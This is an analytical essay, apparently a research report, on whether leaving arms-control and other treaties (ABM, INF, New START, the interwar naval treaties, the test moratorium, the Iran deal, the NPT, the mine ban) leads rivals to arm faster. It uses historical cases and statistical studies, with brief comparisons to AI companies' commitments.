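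A Russian weapons programme that began before the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 could still have been a response to the exit. Bill Clinton's administration had already considered a national missile defence, and Bush said in May 2001 that the United States had to move beyond the treaty's constraints. Russian planners could therefore have been preparing for the treaty's end from about 2000. A programme that began in the early 1990s would be much harder to attribute to the exit.

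Russia's stated reasons for modernizing its arsenal changed over time. In 2001 Putin said the American exit from the ABM Treaty was no threat. In 2014 his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia was modernizing because "the time has come" and would take no part in an arms race. In the statements Trachtenberg and colleagues collect, Putin first blamed the exit in 2018. They think the change reflects worsening relations with Washington, and a reason given 16 years late deserves suspicion. But Putin also claimed in his 2001 statement that Russia could counter American defences, so Russia may already have been planning the weapons to do it.

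Kristensen and colleagues think Russia's modernization is also driven partly by national prestige and a desire to keep up with the United States. We can't separate the effect of leaving the treaty from that of building the interceptors, because Putin blamed both.

The US exit from the ABM Treaty most likely encouraged Russia to develop some weapons designed to get past missile defences, without leading it to build more warheads. The effect was slow and has so far been small. The 12 gliders carry 12 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads. Acton calls the result an arms race, but gives no example of the United States speeding up in response to the new Russian weapons.

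He also says China is following Russia's example. China has put several warheads on some of its missiles, and in the summer of 2021 it twice tested an orbital weapon that could deliver a glider. Trachtenberg and colleagues answer with a finding from 2000 that China had begun its modernization over a decade earlier, probably not in direct response to American missile defence. That may explain why China was modernizing at all, but the finding predates the 2021 tests and so can't explain why China tested that particular weapon.

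### The INF Treaty: a breach and then an exit

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles within a set range, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Both countries could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft. China never joined, and it built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

Russia broke the INF Treaty years before the United States left it. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of developing and testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of roughly 2,500 km. The Kremlin denied the violation. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia deployed the first two battalions with the missile in late 2017, and by December 2018 American intelligence sources counted four, with nearly 100 missiles including spares. Russia later admitted that the missile existed but said its range was legal.

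The United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it, perhaps because it hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. During that time, Russia went from testing the missile to deploying it. In the simple repeated game, Russia's head start would have ended when the United States noticed the breach.

Russia developed, tested and deployed the 9M729 before the American exit, so the missile can't be a response to it. There is also no public confirmation that Russia expanded the force afterwards. In 2026 Kristensen and colleagues still assumed four battalions, with 16 launchers and about 30 nuclear warheads. An exercise near St Petersburg in February 2019 hinted at a possible fifth battalion, but it took place before the treaty ended. Russia did use the missile more openly. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired it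 at Ukraine 23 times since August.

A better candidate for acceleration is the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that Russia first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. Its range is within the limits the treaty banned. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 12 launchers and 72 warheads for it, and Russia has placed some of the missiles in Belarus. Putin said at the time that Russia was developing such weapons in response to American plans to deploy them, and he called the American exit from the treaty in 2019 a mistake.

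The end of the INF Treaty in 2019 made it easier for Russia to deploy the Oreshnik openly, but it is much less clear whether it made Russia want the missile. The timing and the stated reason are consistent with that, but Russia had already been willing to break the treaty for the 9M729. The Pentagon also says the Oreshnik derives from the RS-26 Rubezh, an earlier Russian missile, so the work didn't start from nothing after 2019. The war in Ukraine also gave Russia a strong motive to develop long-range conventional missiles and show them off.

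An exit can thus free the rival as well as the party that leaves. A rival that wanted all along to build weapons the treaty restricted can now do so without having to hide them. Its programme may grow even if the exit hasn't frightened it at all, though to outsiders this growth looks much like a fearful response.

In August 2019, a couple of weeks after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. It could not have prepared the test from scratch in that time, so the programme was already under way when the treaty ended. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles in the formerly banned range to the Philippines, within reach of China. Russia's breach gave the United States a reason to leave the treaty, but this deployment had at least as much to do with Chinese missiles, which would not have been limited whatever the United States or Russia decided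 about the treaty.

After the INF Treaty ended, Putin offered a moratorium on deploying missiles of the banned class in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO governments did not accept the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said Russia no longer felt bound by the moratorium and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. By then Russia had already used the Oreshnik in combat, and Putin had said in December 2024 that he would send it to Belarus. The announcement is therefore poor evidence about what led Russia to build the Oreshnik.

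### New START

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It did not restrict missile defences or count stored warheads, which either side could later load onto its missiles (TASS, *FACTBOX*, 2026). Both countries met the limits by February 2018. In 2021 they used the only extension the treaty allowed, so both knew it would end in February 2026 unless they agreed on something new. Either country could therefore have started preparing five years ahead.

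Russia withdrew its cooperation with New START in stages. In August 2022 it closed its sites to American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions had made it impossible for its own inspectors to travel to the United States. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. Verification collapsed, but Putin said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits.

The last official Russian figures, from September 2022, list 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the US State Department said it could no longer confirm that Russia was complying. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia, in turn, said the United States had wrongly left 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers out of its count by declaring them converted, according to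 Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an account from Russian state media.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. "If it expires, it expires," Donald Trump said. According to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), he called the treaty badly negotiated and said that Russia was grossly violating it. An American assistant secretary of state then formally rejected Putin's offer. Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention that the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months.

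The most recent detailed estimates of the two arsenals date from the first weeks after New START expired. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the American figures, and Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026) breaks them down.

| Estimated warheads | United States, February 2026 | Russia, March 2026 |
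|---|---|---|
| In the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Of these, on long-range missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| Of these, at long-range bomber bases | 300 | 200 |

The American total also includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. Both totals exceed 1,550, but the treaty counted differently, treating each bomber as one warhead however many weapons its base held. Russia's figure for missiles alone is also slightly above 1,550. Kristensen and colleagues still say that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits, and warn that all their warhead numbers are quite uncertain.

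A year earlier, the same group had estimated that Russia had 1,718 deployed warheads. Kristensen and Korda say the increase of 78 comes partly from a reassessment based on new information, so we shouldn't treat all of it as new deployments made as the treaty ran out.

These estimates are a baseline for what happens after New START, but they can't yet show the effect of losing the treaty. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could raise its number of deployed warheads by up to 60% without building new missiles. They estimate, for example, that its SS-18 missiles carry five warheads each but have room for ten. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but fully loading its submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on its land-based missiles could take several years. The United States has about 1,930 warheads stored in reserve, although it plans to retire several hundred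 by 2030.

Building new missiles takes much longer. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late. The American Sentinel is about 81% over its original cost and at least four years late, so the United States will have to keep its current land-based missiles until at least 2050. Both countries began these programmes while New START was in force, and neither could finish sooner just because the treaty had expired. If either government decided in February 2026 to build more missiles, the results would hardly show yet. Extra warheads on bombers and submarines would come sooner, but outsiders may not notice them because the treaty's data exchanges have ended.

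Diplomacy has produced little since. In August 2026, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the United States and Russia were not holding talks. A Russian envoy had blamed the lapse on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably its reserve of stored warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

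Some American analysts want a larger arsenal. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026), from the Atlantic Council think tank, recommends about 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, roughly a third more than the United States has now. This is not government policy, and the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 did not mention New START.

If the United States did expand its arsenal, it would be hard to attribute this to the end of New START. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, while the treaty was still in force, and SIPRI expects it to keep growing. China already has more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either the United States or Russia. Kristensen and colleagues also say that concern about Russia's modernization and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine has led the United States, Britain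 and France to decide to enlarge their arsenals. Either development could have led the United States to exceed 1,550 even if Russia had agreed to a new limit.

New START is weak evidence that leaving a treaty sets off an arms race, though that could change. Russia suspended its participation but later offered to keep to the limits for at least a year. It gave up little by offering this while the war in Ukraine was occupying its arms industry, and it may have partly wanted to make the United States look responsible for the treaty's lapse. Even so, a government that wanted to build as many warheads as possible would have had less reason to make the offer.

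### Does American action drive Russian arming?

The argument over the ABM Treaty is part of a much older one about the action-reaction theory. This theory holds that American weapons programmes are the main reason Moscow builds its own, and that Moscow would hold back if Washington did. Trachtenberg and colleagues reject both claims, though they accept that each side pays attention to what the other builds.

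Their best evidence comes from the Cold War. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, the Soviet Union carried out its largest build-up of strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters had expected limits on defence to slow the growth of offensive forces. In 1969 an analyst estimated that Soviet spending on strategic forces was $16–18 billion a year and rising, while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, says the United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each and Moscow did not follow.

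This is strong evidence that American restraint often failed to produce Soviet restraint, but weaker evidence about how rivals respond when a country leaves a treaty. The ABM Treaty limited defences, so the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles after 1972 did not break it, and the Soviet Union might have built even more without the treaty. A rival that keeps building under a treaty can also change what it builds once the treaty ends.

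Trachtenberg and colleagues also rely heavily on interviews with former American officials from both Democratic and Republican administrations. These officials know firsthand why Washington built its weapons, but they have much less direct knowledge of why Moscow built its own, which is the disputed point.

Two older studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite are more useful here, and neither supports the strongest version of either side's case. A Pentagon history from 1981 found that neither country had developed its strategic forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. It described complex patterns of mutual influence and warned against sweeping generalizations. A 1995 study for the Pentagon found that the Soviet Union did respond to American technological advances, but that it built so many weapons mainly because its own arms industry wanted steady production.

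The 1995 finding matches what happened after 2002, when Russia cut its warheads and developed new ways to get past missile defences. Trachtenberg and colleagues, who look mostly at the warheads, see no arms race, while Acton sees one in the new delivery systems. Both describe real developments, so much of their disagreement is about what should count as an arms race.

Acton disagrees with Trachtenberg and colleagues on one important fact, which is when Russia began serious work on its new weapons. He relies on the date of a test, and they rely on officials' recollections. Russian design orders and budgets from about 1999 to 2004 could settle when serious work on the glider began. If funding jumped after Bush's speech in May 2001 or his withdrawal notice that December, Acton's case would be much stronger. If it had been growing steadily since the 1990s, Trachtenberg and colleagues would probably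 be right about that weapon.

Even complete archives would not settle what would have happened if the ABM Treaty had survived. Acton believes that a lasting limit on missile defences would have calmed Russian and Chinese fears and made at least some of the new weapons unnecessary. Trachtenberg and colleagues believe that Moscow would have armed according to its own ambitions, as it did in the 1970s. Russia's leaders might also have doubted that the treaty would last, since the United States had been openly considering a national missile defence before Bush took office, and so might have developed the glider as insurance while the treaty was still in force.

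## Exits that were followed by a race, and exits that were not

When the three nuclear treaties ended, Russia was slow to change what it built, and often did so for reasons it already had. Some other exits had much quicker effects. In 1962, soon after a testing halt of almost three years ended, the Soviet Union and the United States set off more nuclear explosions than in any other year. But when North Korea left the treaty that bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, neither South Korea nor Japan built any.

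### Japan leaves the naval treaties

Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of these ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3. On the same scale, France and Italy could have 1.75 each. No new ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore above 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and postponed new battleships until the end of 1936.

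The ratio divided the Japanese navy. The Treaty Faction accepted it, partly because Japan could not match what American shipyards might build without a limit. The Fleet Faction, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted equality and won the argument. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so the limits stayed in force until 31 December 1936.

Japan used those two years to prepare. In October 1934, before Japan gave notice, its naval staff had asked for studies of a huge new battleship, and its designers drew up about two dozen versions. The result was the Yamato class, with 18.1-inch guns and a displacement of about 64,000 tons. Japan began building the first ship in November 1937. The treaty restricted building such a ship but not designing one, so Japan could do much of the work without violating it.

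Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936, after Japan walked out of the talks. They lowered the limit on guns to 14 inches, but agreed that it would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and in July 1937 the United States switched its next battleships, the North Carolina class, from 14-inch to 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on the battleships it had already started because a change would have delayed them.

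The new treaty also let its members exceed 35,000 tons if an outsider did. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan about reports that it was building larger ships, and Japan declined to answer. In June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons, which the United States used for its Iowa class. These provisions worked much like the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies. They also make this naval effect the easiest to trace, because the three governments followed a response to Japan staying out that they had written down in advance.

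The growth of the American fleet is harder to attribute to Japan's exit. Congress passed three large naval acts in these years:

| Act | What it authorised | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | Building up to the treaty limits | Japan had not yet given notice |
| May 1938 | About 20% more tonnage | Japan had invaded China in July 1937, and Germany had annexed Austria in March 1938 |
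| July 1940 | About 70% more tonnage | France had fallen to Germany in June |

The 1934 act came nine months before Japan's notice. Some members of Congress may have expected Japan to leave, but the act stayed within the treaty limits, and the American navy was well below them. Even if the treaties had survived, the United States would have started replacing its old battleships in 1937, because the treaties postponed replacement only until then.

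The later acts exceeded the old limits, which would have been unlawful for the United States while the treaties were in force. The 1940 act alone authorised 385,000 tons of new battleships and battlecruisers, more than Japan's whole quota under the treaty that the Fleet Faction had found so unfair. Japan's exit, announced in 1934, led the United States to build bigger battleships with bigger guns, but the wars in Asia and Europe probably explain most of the increase in their number.

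### The nuclear test moratorium

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his country would not resume unless the West did. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

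At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb on 1 September. The announcement makes this an exit. But it came with almost no notice, and Khrushchev had told his scientists in July to prepare, so the Soviet Union got much of the head start that a party usually gains only by breaching a commitment.

The United States and Britain first offered to ban atmospheric tests. On 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, President Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground, and the first test followed on 15 September. Sources differ by two or three tests on some Soviet totals.

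| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | about 35 | 77 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | just under 60 | 10 |
| 1962 | just under 80 | 96 |

The American response meets the criteria of timing and stated reasons more clearly than almost any other. Kennedy acted within days and gave the Soviet explosions as his reason. But his military and weapons scientists had already been pressing him to resume testing, and the United States could test within two weeks only because it had kept some ability to test underground. It might have resumed eventually even if the Soviet Union had kept its word.

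The United States had not kept the same ability to test in the atmosphere. The US Air Force had disbanded the unit that supported atmospheric tests on 16 August 1961, about two weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing. American atmospheric tests did not restart until April 1962, after what must have been a frantic effort to rebuild the programme. The disbanding and the delay are good evidence that the United States wasn't already planning an early return to atmospheric tests. The Soviet exit caused the 1962 series more clearly than any other part of the American response.

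The Berlin crisis may also have made Khrushchev keener to test and Kennedy less able to hold back. East Germany had started building the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961, and the American and Soviet governments were preparing for a possible war over the city. But the crisis doesn't explain why Kennedy waited for three Soviet explosions before ordering American tests to resume.

Some of the burst was also a backlog, because weapons designers had kept working during the halt and had nearly three years of ideas to try. The tests of 1961 and 1962, averaged over the four years from 1959 to 1962, come to about 35 a year for the Soviet Union and about 26 for the United States. Neither average is above that country's total for 1958, although 1958 was unusually busy because both countries had rushed to test before the halt. The exit produced an intense race for about 16 months, but it is less clear that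 the two countries tested more over the whole period than they would have without a moratorium.

On 5 August 1963, less than two years after the Soviet exit, the rivals signed a stronger agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how to detect them. The burst of testing may have helped, since by then each side had carried out many of the atmospheric tests it most wanted. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and people around the world were alarmed about radioactive fallout, so the treaty might have come anyway.

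The United States also prepared for another exit by setting up a Test Readiness Program in 1963 to maintain the equipment and skills it would need to resume atmospheric testing if the new treaty collapsed. Such preparation makes the other side less tempted to leave, because it reduces the head start that side could gain. It also allows a faster response if the other side leaves anyway.

### The Iran nuclear deal

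Unlike the test moratorium, in which all three countries had promised the same thing, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was an exchange in which Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and the other parties lifted sanctions. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Iran could raise that share only to 3.67%, and could keep about 203 kg of uranium enriched to that level. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran complied.

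On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal and restore its sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, as the IAEA repeatedly confirmed. Iran hoped the European parties would find a way to keep its trade going, but they largely failed. It then exceeded the limits in steps.

| Date | What Iran did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
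| May 2019 | Said it would no longer observe the limit on its stockpile | The United States had ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
| July 2019 | Passed the stockpile limit and enriched to about 4.5% | Iran's 60-day deadline for European help had run out |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | A leading Iranian nuclear scientist had been murdered, and parliament had passed a law requiring the step |
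| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | An explosion had damaged Iran's main enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel |

Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA usually counts about 42 kg of 60% uranium as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* gives figures of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. The total is about 45 times what the deal allowed.

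Iran's first steps past the limits in 2019 are strong evidence that an exit can make another party accelerate. They came after the exit, and Iran named the restored sanctions as its reason at the time. IAEA inspectors had measured the programme before the exit, so we know that Iran had been within the limits. Iran already had the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the staff, which let it respond quickly. That capacity doesn't explain why it responded, since Iran had stayed within the limits for more than three years while having it.

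The United States had lifted sanctions in exchange for Iran's limits, and restoring them was the main part of its exit, so the sanctions are not a separate cause. Iran was then in much the same position as the weaker country in *The IAEA Solution* once the leader stops sharing.

Without the murder and the explosion, Iran might have taken the later steps, enriching to 20% and then 60%, more slowly or not at all. But both events were probably part of a campaign against a programme that had been growing since 2019, so the exit may have contributed to them indirectly. Iran was also bargaining. It announced its early steps in advance, spaced them about two months apart and said it would reverse them in return for sanctions relief. If it had been rushing to build a bomb, it would have had reason to move faster and more quietly.

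Whatever Iran intended, the United States was not building anything that Iran had to match. Only Iran accelerated, and the deal still bound it. The United States had given up a promise about trade, which it could restore or withdraw with a signature, and Iran responded by building up a stockpile that could not be undone that way.

Iran's response also continued after the deal formally ended in October 2025. Iran shut IAEA inspectors out of its enrichment sites after the June 2025 strikes. In November 2026, nine months after the United States and Israel started another war against Iran, the inspectors still could not say where the uranium was, The Business Times reported. The IAEA's director general wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it from peaceful use. Iran has long denied that it wants a bomb.

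### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. A member must give three months' notice before leaving. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors. That agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served almost all of its notice in 1993.

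North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. By one estimate it had about 60 warheads in 2025. South Korea and Japan were within range of its missiles, had advanced nuclear industries and could afford a weapons programme. Japan also owned tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, though most of it was in Britain and France. Neither country has built a bomb, which suggests that fear and technical ability are not enough to start a race.

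American protection is probably the main reason. The United States has treaties with both countries and says it would defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. Within days of the 2006 test, its secretary of state flew to Tokyo to repeat the promise. A government that trusts this promise gains little from having its own bomb. Building one would also put American protection at risk and could cut off foreign fuel for its reactors.

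South Korea's earlier history supports this explanation. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme in about 1970, when President Nixon was withdrawing some of the American troops who protected it. North Korea had no nuclear weapons then, but American protection seemed weaker. After the United States found out and threatened to cut its support, South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and gradually gave up the programme. Thirty years later it faced a far greater nuclear threat, but the alliance was intact and it didn't build a bomb.

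There are other explanations, especially for Japan. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many Japanese voters strongly opposed nuclear weapons, and the government had declared in 1967 that Japan would not possess, make or host them. In South Korea, by contrast, around 70% of voters in recent polls have said they want their country to have its own bomb, so public opinion can hardly be what has restrained the government.

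North Korea's announcement in January 2003 may also have been less alarming than it looks now. American officials had believed since the 1990s that the country might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. If its neighbours believed this too, the announcement changed their expectations only a little. The nuclear test in 2006 was bigger news, but it didn't lead South Korea or Japan to build a bomb either.

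Japan and South Korea did respond with non-nuclear weapons. Japan decided to buy a missile defence system in December 2003, but it had been researching such defences since a North Korean missile flew over it in 1998. South Korea has built longer-range conventional missiles, and the United States gradually lifted its limits on them. North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes caused much of this, and they would have worried its neighbours even if it had stayed in the treaty.

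Keeping South Korea from building a bomb has required repeated effort. In January 2023 its president said publicly that the country might need nuclear weapons if the threat grew. That April the United States promised to involve South Korea in planning for a nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. In July an American submarine able to carry nuclear missiles docked in Busan. South Korea's restraint depends on continued effort by a third country, the United States, and might not last if that country lost interest.

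### Leaving the mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to make, keep, transfer or use antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. No country had left it before 2025. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August that year. The closeness of these dates does not show that the first exits prompted the others.

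The five governments gave a different reason. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving because of Russia's aggression and the growing threat to NATO members near Russia and Belarus (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Russia had never joined the treaty. It has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since it invaded in 2022 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

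The order in which countries announce their exits can mislead about what caused them. Finland announced its plan to leave on 1 April 2025, two weeks after the joint statement. But by 13 December 2024 it was already studying whether it needed mines and whether to change its position on the treaty, according to the Finnish Government's *President and Ministerial Committee on Foreign and Security Policy* (2024). Its decision rested on a report by its own armed forces, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament*. The other countries' example did not start the review, though it may have made the decision easier to announce.

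Estonia is closer to a case of copying. Its defence minister said in March 2025 that the commander of its armed forces saw no need for the mines and that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them. Estonia was leaving because the region's countries should decide "in solidarity and coordination", according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Its exit therefore depended partly on its neighbours' decisions, but as a favour to allies rather than a response to a threat from them. It also shows that a country can follow others out of a commitment without building anything.

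Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister said it was important to preserve the stigma against a weapon that goes on killing long after a war, as Fouche reported for Reuters in April 2025. So a shared threat was not enough by itself to make a country leave. At a meeting of the treaty's members, Norway said it was worried about "knock-on effects" from the exits.

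Two later events are weak evidence of such effects. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, but it had been using mines since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch. In December 2025 the US defence secretary cancelled a 2022 policy that had restricted American use of mines, as Abramson reports. That change probably had more to do with American politics than with Finland or Poland, since the United States never joined the treaty and the first Trump administration had loosened a similar policy in 2020.

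Some of the countries that left do plan to rearm. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Each had destroyed a stockpile of about a million a decade earlier. Abramson says Lithuania also plans to produce mines. These countries could not have carried out their plans without leaving the treaty, so the exits matter even though they didn't cause one another.

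Russia, their main rival, was never bound by the treaty and was already using mines on a large scale, so the exits could not end any Russian restraint. Belarus is a better test of whether the exits provoke a reaction, because it is a treaty member and borders Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. It had not left by November 2026. The National reports that the treaty had 162 members by then, including Lebanon, which had recently joined. But most of the Polish and Finnish mines are still to come, and Belarus might yet respond to them.

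### What separates the cases

| Who dropped what | Response by others | Delay | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval limits, notice in December 1934 | The United States built battleships with bigger guns and then larger hulls, and greatly enlarged its fleet | Two and a half years for the guns, three and a half for the new size limit | Old ships needed replacing, and war broke out in Asia and Europe |
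| Soviet Union, test moratorium, August 1961 | The United States resumed testing | Two weeks underground, nearly eight months in the atmosphere | The Berlin crisis, pressure from the American military and a backlog of designs |
| United States, Iran deal, May 2018 | Iran raised enrichment from 3.67% to 60% | One year to the first step, three to 60% | Attacks on the programme, and a wish for bargaining power |
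| North Korea, NPT, January 2003 | South Korea and Japan built no nuclear weapons but improved their missiles and missile defences | No nuclear response in over 20 years | Both had long suspected a North Korean bomb, and Japanese voters opposed having one |
| Five European states, mine ban, 2025 | No clear response by Russia or Belarus | None by November 2026 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine led several members to leave at once |

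The parties that most clearly sped up had been holding back in exchange for something. The United States had stopped testing because the Soviet Union had, and Iran had limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Russia had never given up mines in exchange for Finnish or Polish restraint, so it had no restraint of its own to end when they left. South Korea and Japan fall in between. They had joined the NPT partly on the understanding that their neighbours would stay non-nuclear too, but they also relied on an American guarantee, which remained in place after North Korea left.

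That guarantee also gave South Korea something to lose by responding, since building a bomb could have driven away its main protector. Iran had already lost most of what it stood to gain from restraint. A rival is most likely to accelerate when it has a reason to respond and little left to lose.

Technical readiness seems to affect when a rival responds more than whether it does. The United States could test nuclear weapons underground within two weeks because it had kept the ability, and Iran could enrich uranium further within weeks of deciding to, while new battleships took years to build. Japan had the industry and the plutonium for a bomb but did not make one.

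We can't tell from these five cases how often an exit leads to a race. They were chosen because their outcomes differ, so it would be wrong to conclude that three exits in five make someone accelerate. Historians also write much more about exits that came before wars and crises than about those that nobody noticed, so a random sample would probably contain more quiet exits. The cases also leave out breaches that stayed hidden for years, such as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

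## What statistical studies and experiments show

Statisticians can avoid the bias of hand-picked cases by counting every exit from a commitment over several decades, and experimenters can randomly choose who hears about an exit. So far they have mostly measured how many treaties countries sign, what voters support, and similar outcomes, which give only indirect evidence about whether rivals speed up.

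### How partners treat a country that leaves

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) asked whether countries cooperate less with a state that has left a treaty. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. Countries left these treaties 572 times while other members stayed. Schmidt analysed the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave, because countries that expect more departures may change their behaviour in advance.

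For each exit, Schmidt compared the treaty's other members with similar countries outside it that shared some other treaty with the leaver. Schmidt counted how many of the leaver's treaties each group ratified per year, before and after the exit. The estimated effect is the change in the members' rate minus the change in the outsiders' rate. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the exit, as they had in the years before it.

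In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer of that state's treaties, relative to states outside the treaty. For an average treaty with about 25 members, this comes to 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The effect was larger when the departing state was a major power or the treaty had many members.

To check whether relations were already souring before the exit, Schmidt reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no drop before the real date. The outsiders did not become less cooperative after the exit, although they could read about it too. This counts against the idea that an exit mainly reveals an untrustworthy character, since that should put everyone off. Governments seem to react most to promises broken to them. Anthropic's competitors resemble the outsiders in that they had no agreement with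 it, but they have more reason than most outsiders to care what it does next.

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt also left out bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty and New START. The UN's records include many exits that hardly mattered and omit countries that stopped complying without formally leaving. Schmidt thinks both problems with the records make the estimate too small.

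The bigger limitation is that ratifying fewer treaties with a country doesn't mean arming against it. A government angry about an exit can refuse to join a fisheries agreement without changing its military budget. It can also sign a treaty while developing new weapons, as Russia may have done in 2002.

Partners and rivals can also respond to the same exit in opposite ways. In March 1966 France announced that it would leave a NATO agreement on troops stationed in other member countries. American and West German officials wanted to punish France in the negotiations that followed. The Soviet Union, NATO's main adversary, saw an opportunity, and its ambassador in Paris said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Schmidt tells this story to explain the partners' anger, but it also shows a rival responding to an exit with diplomacy.

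### Whether others leave too

An exit could also spread if other parties copied it. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had drifted from other members' or when they were losing power. Some withdrawals came in clusters, but the two researchers say contagion between countries is not the norm. They attribute the clusters mostly to geopolitical turmoil, or to one country leaving several organisations after political change at home. The exits from the mine ban fit this pattern.

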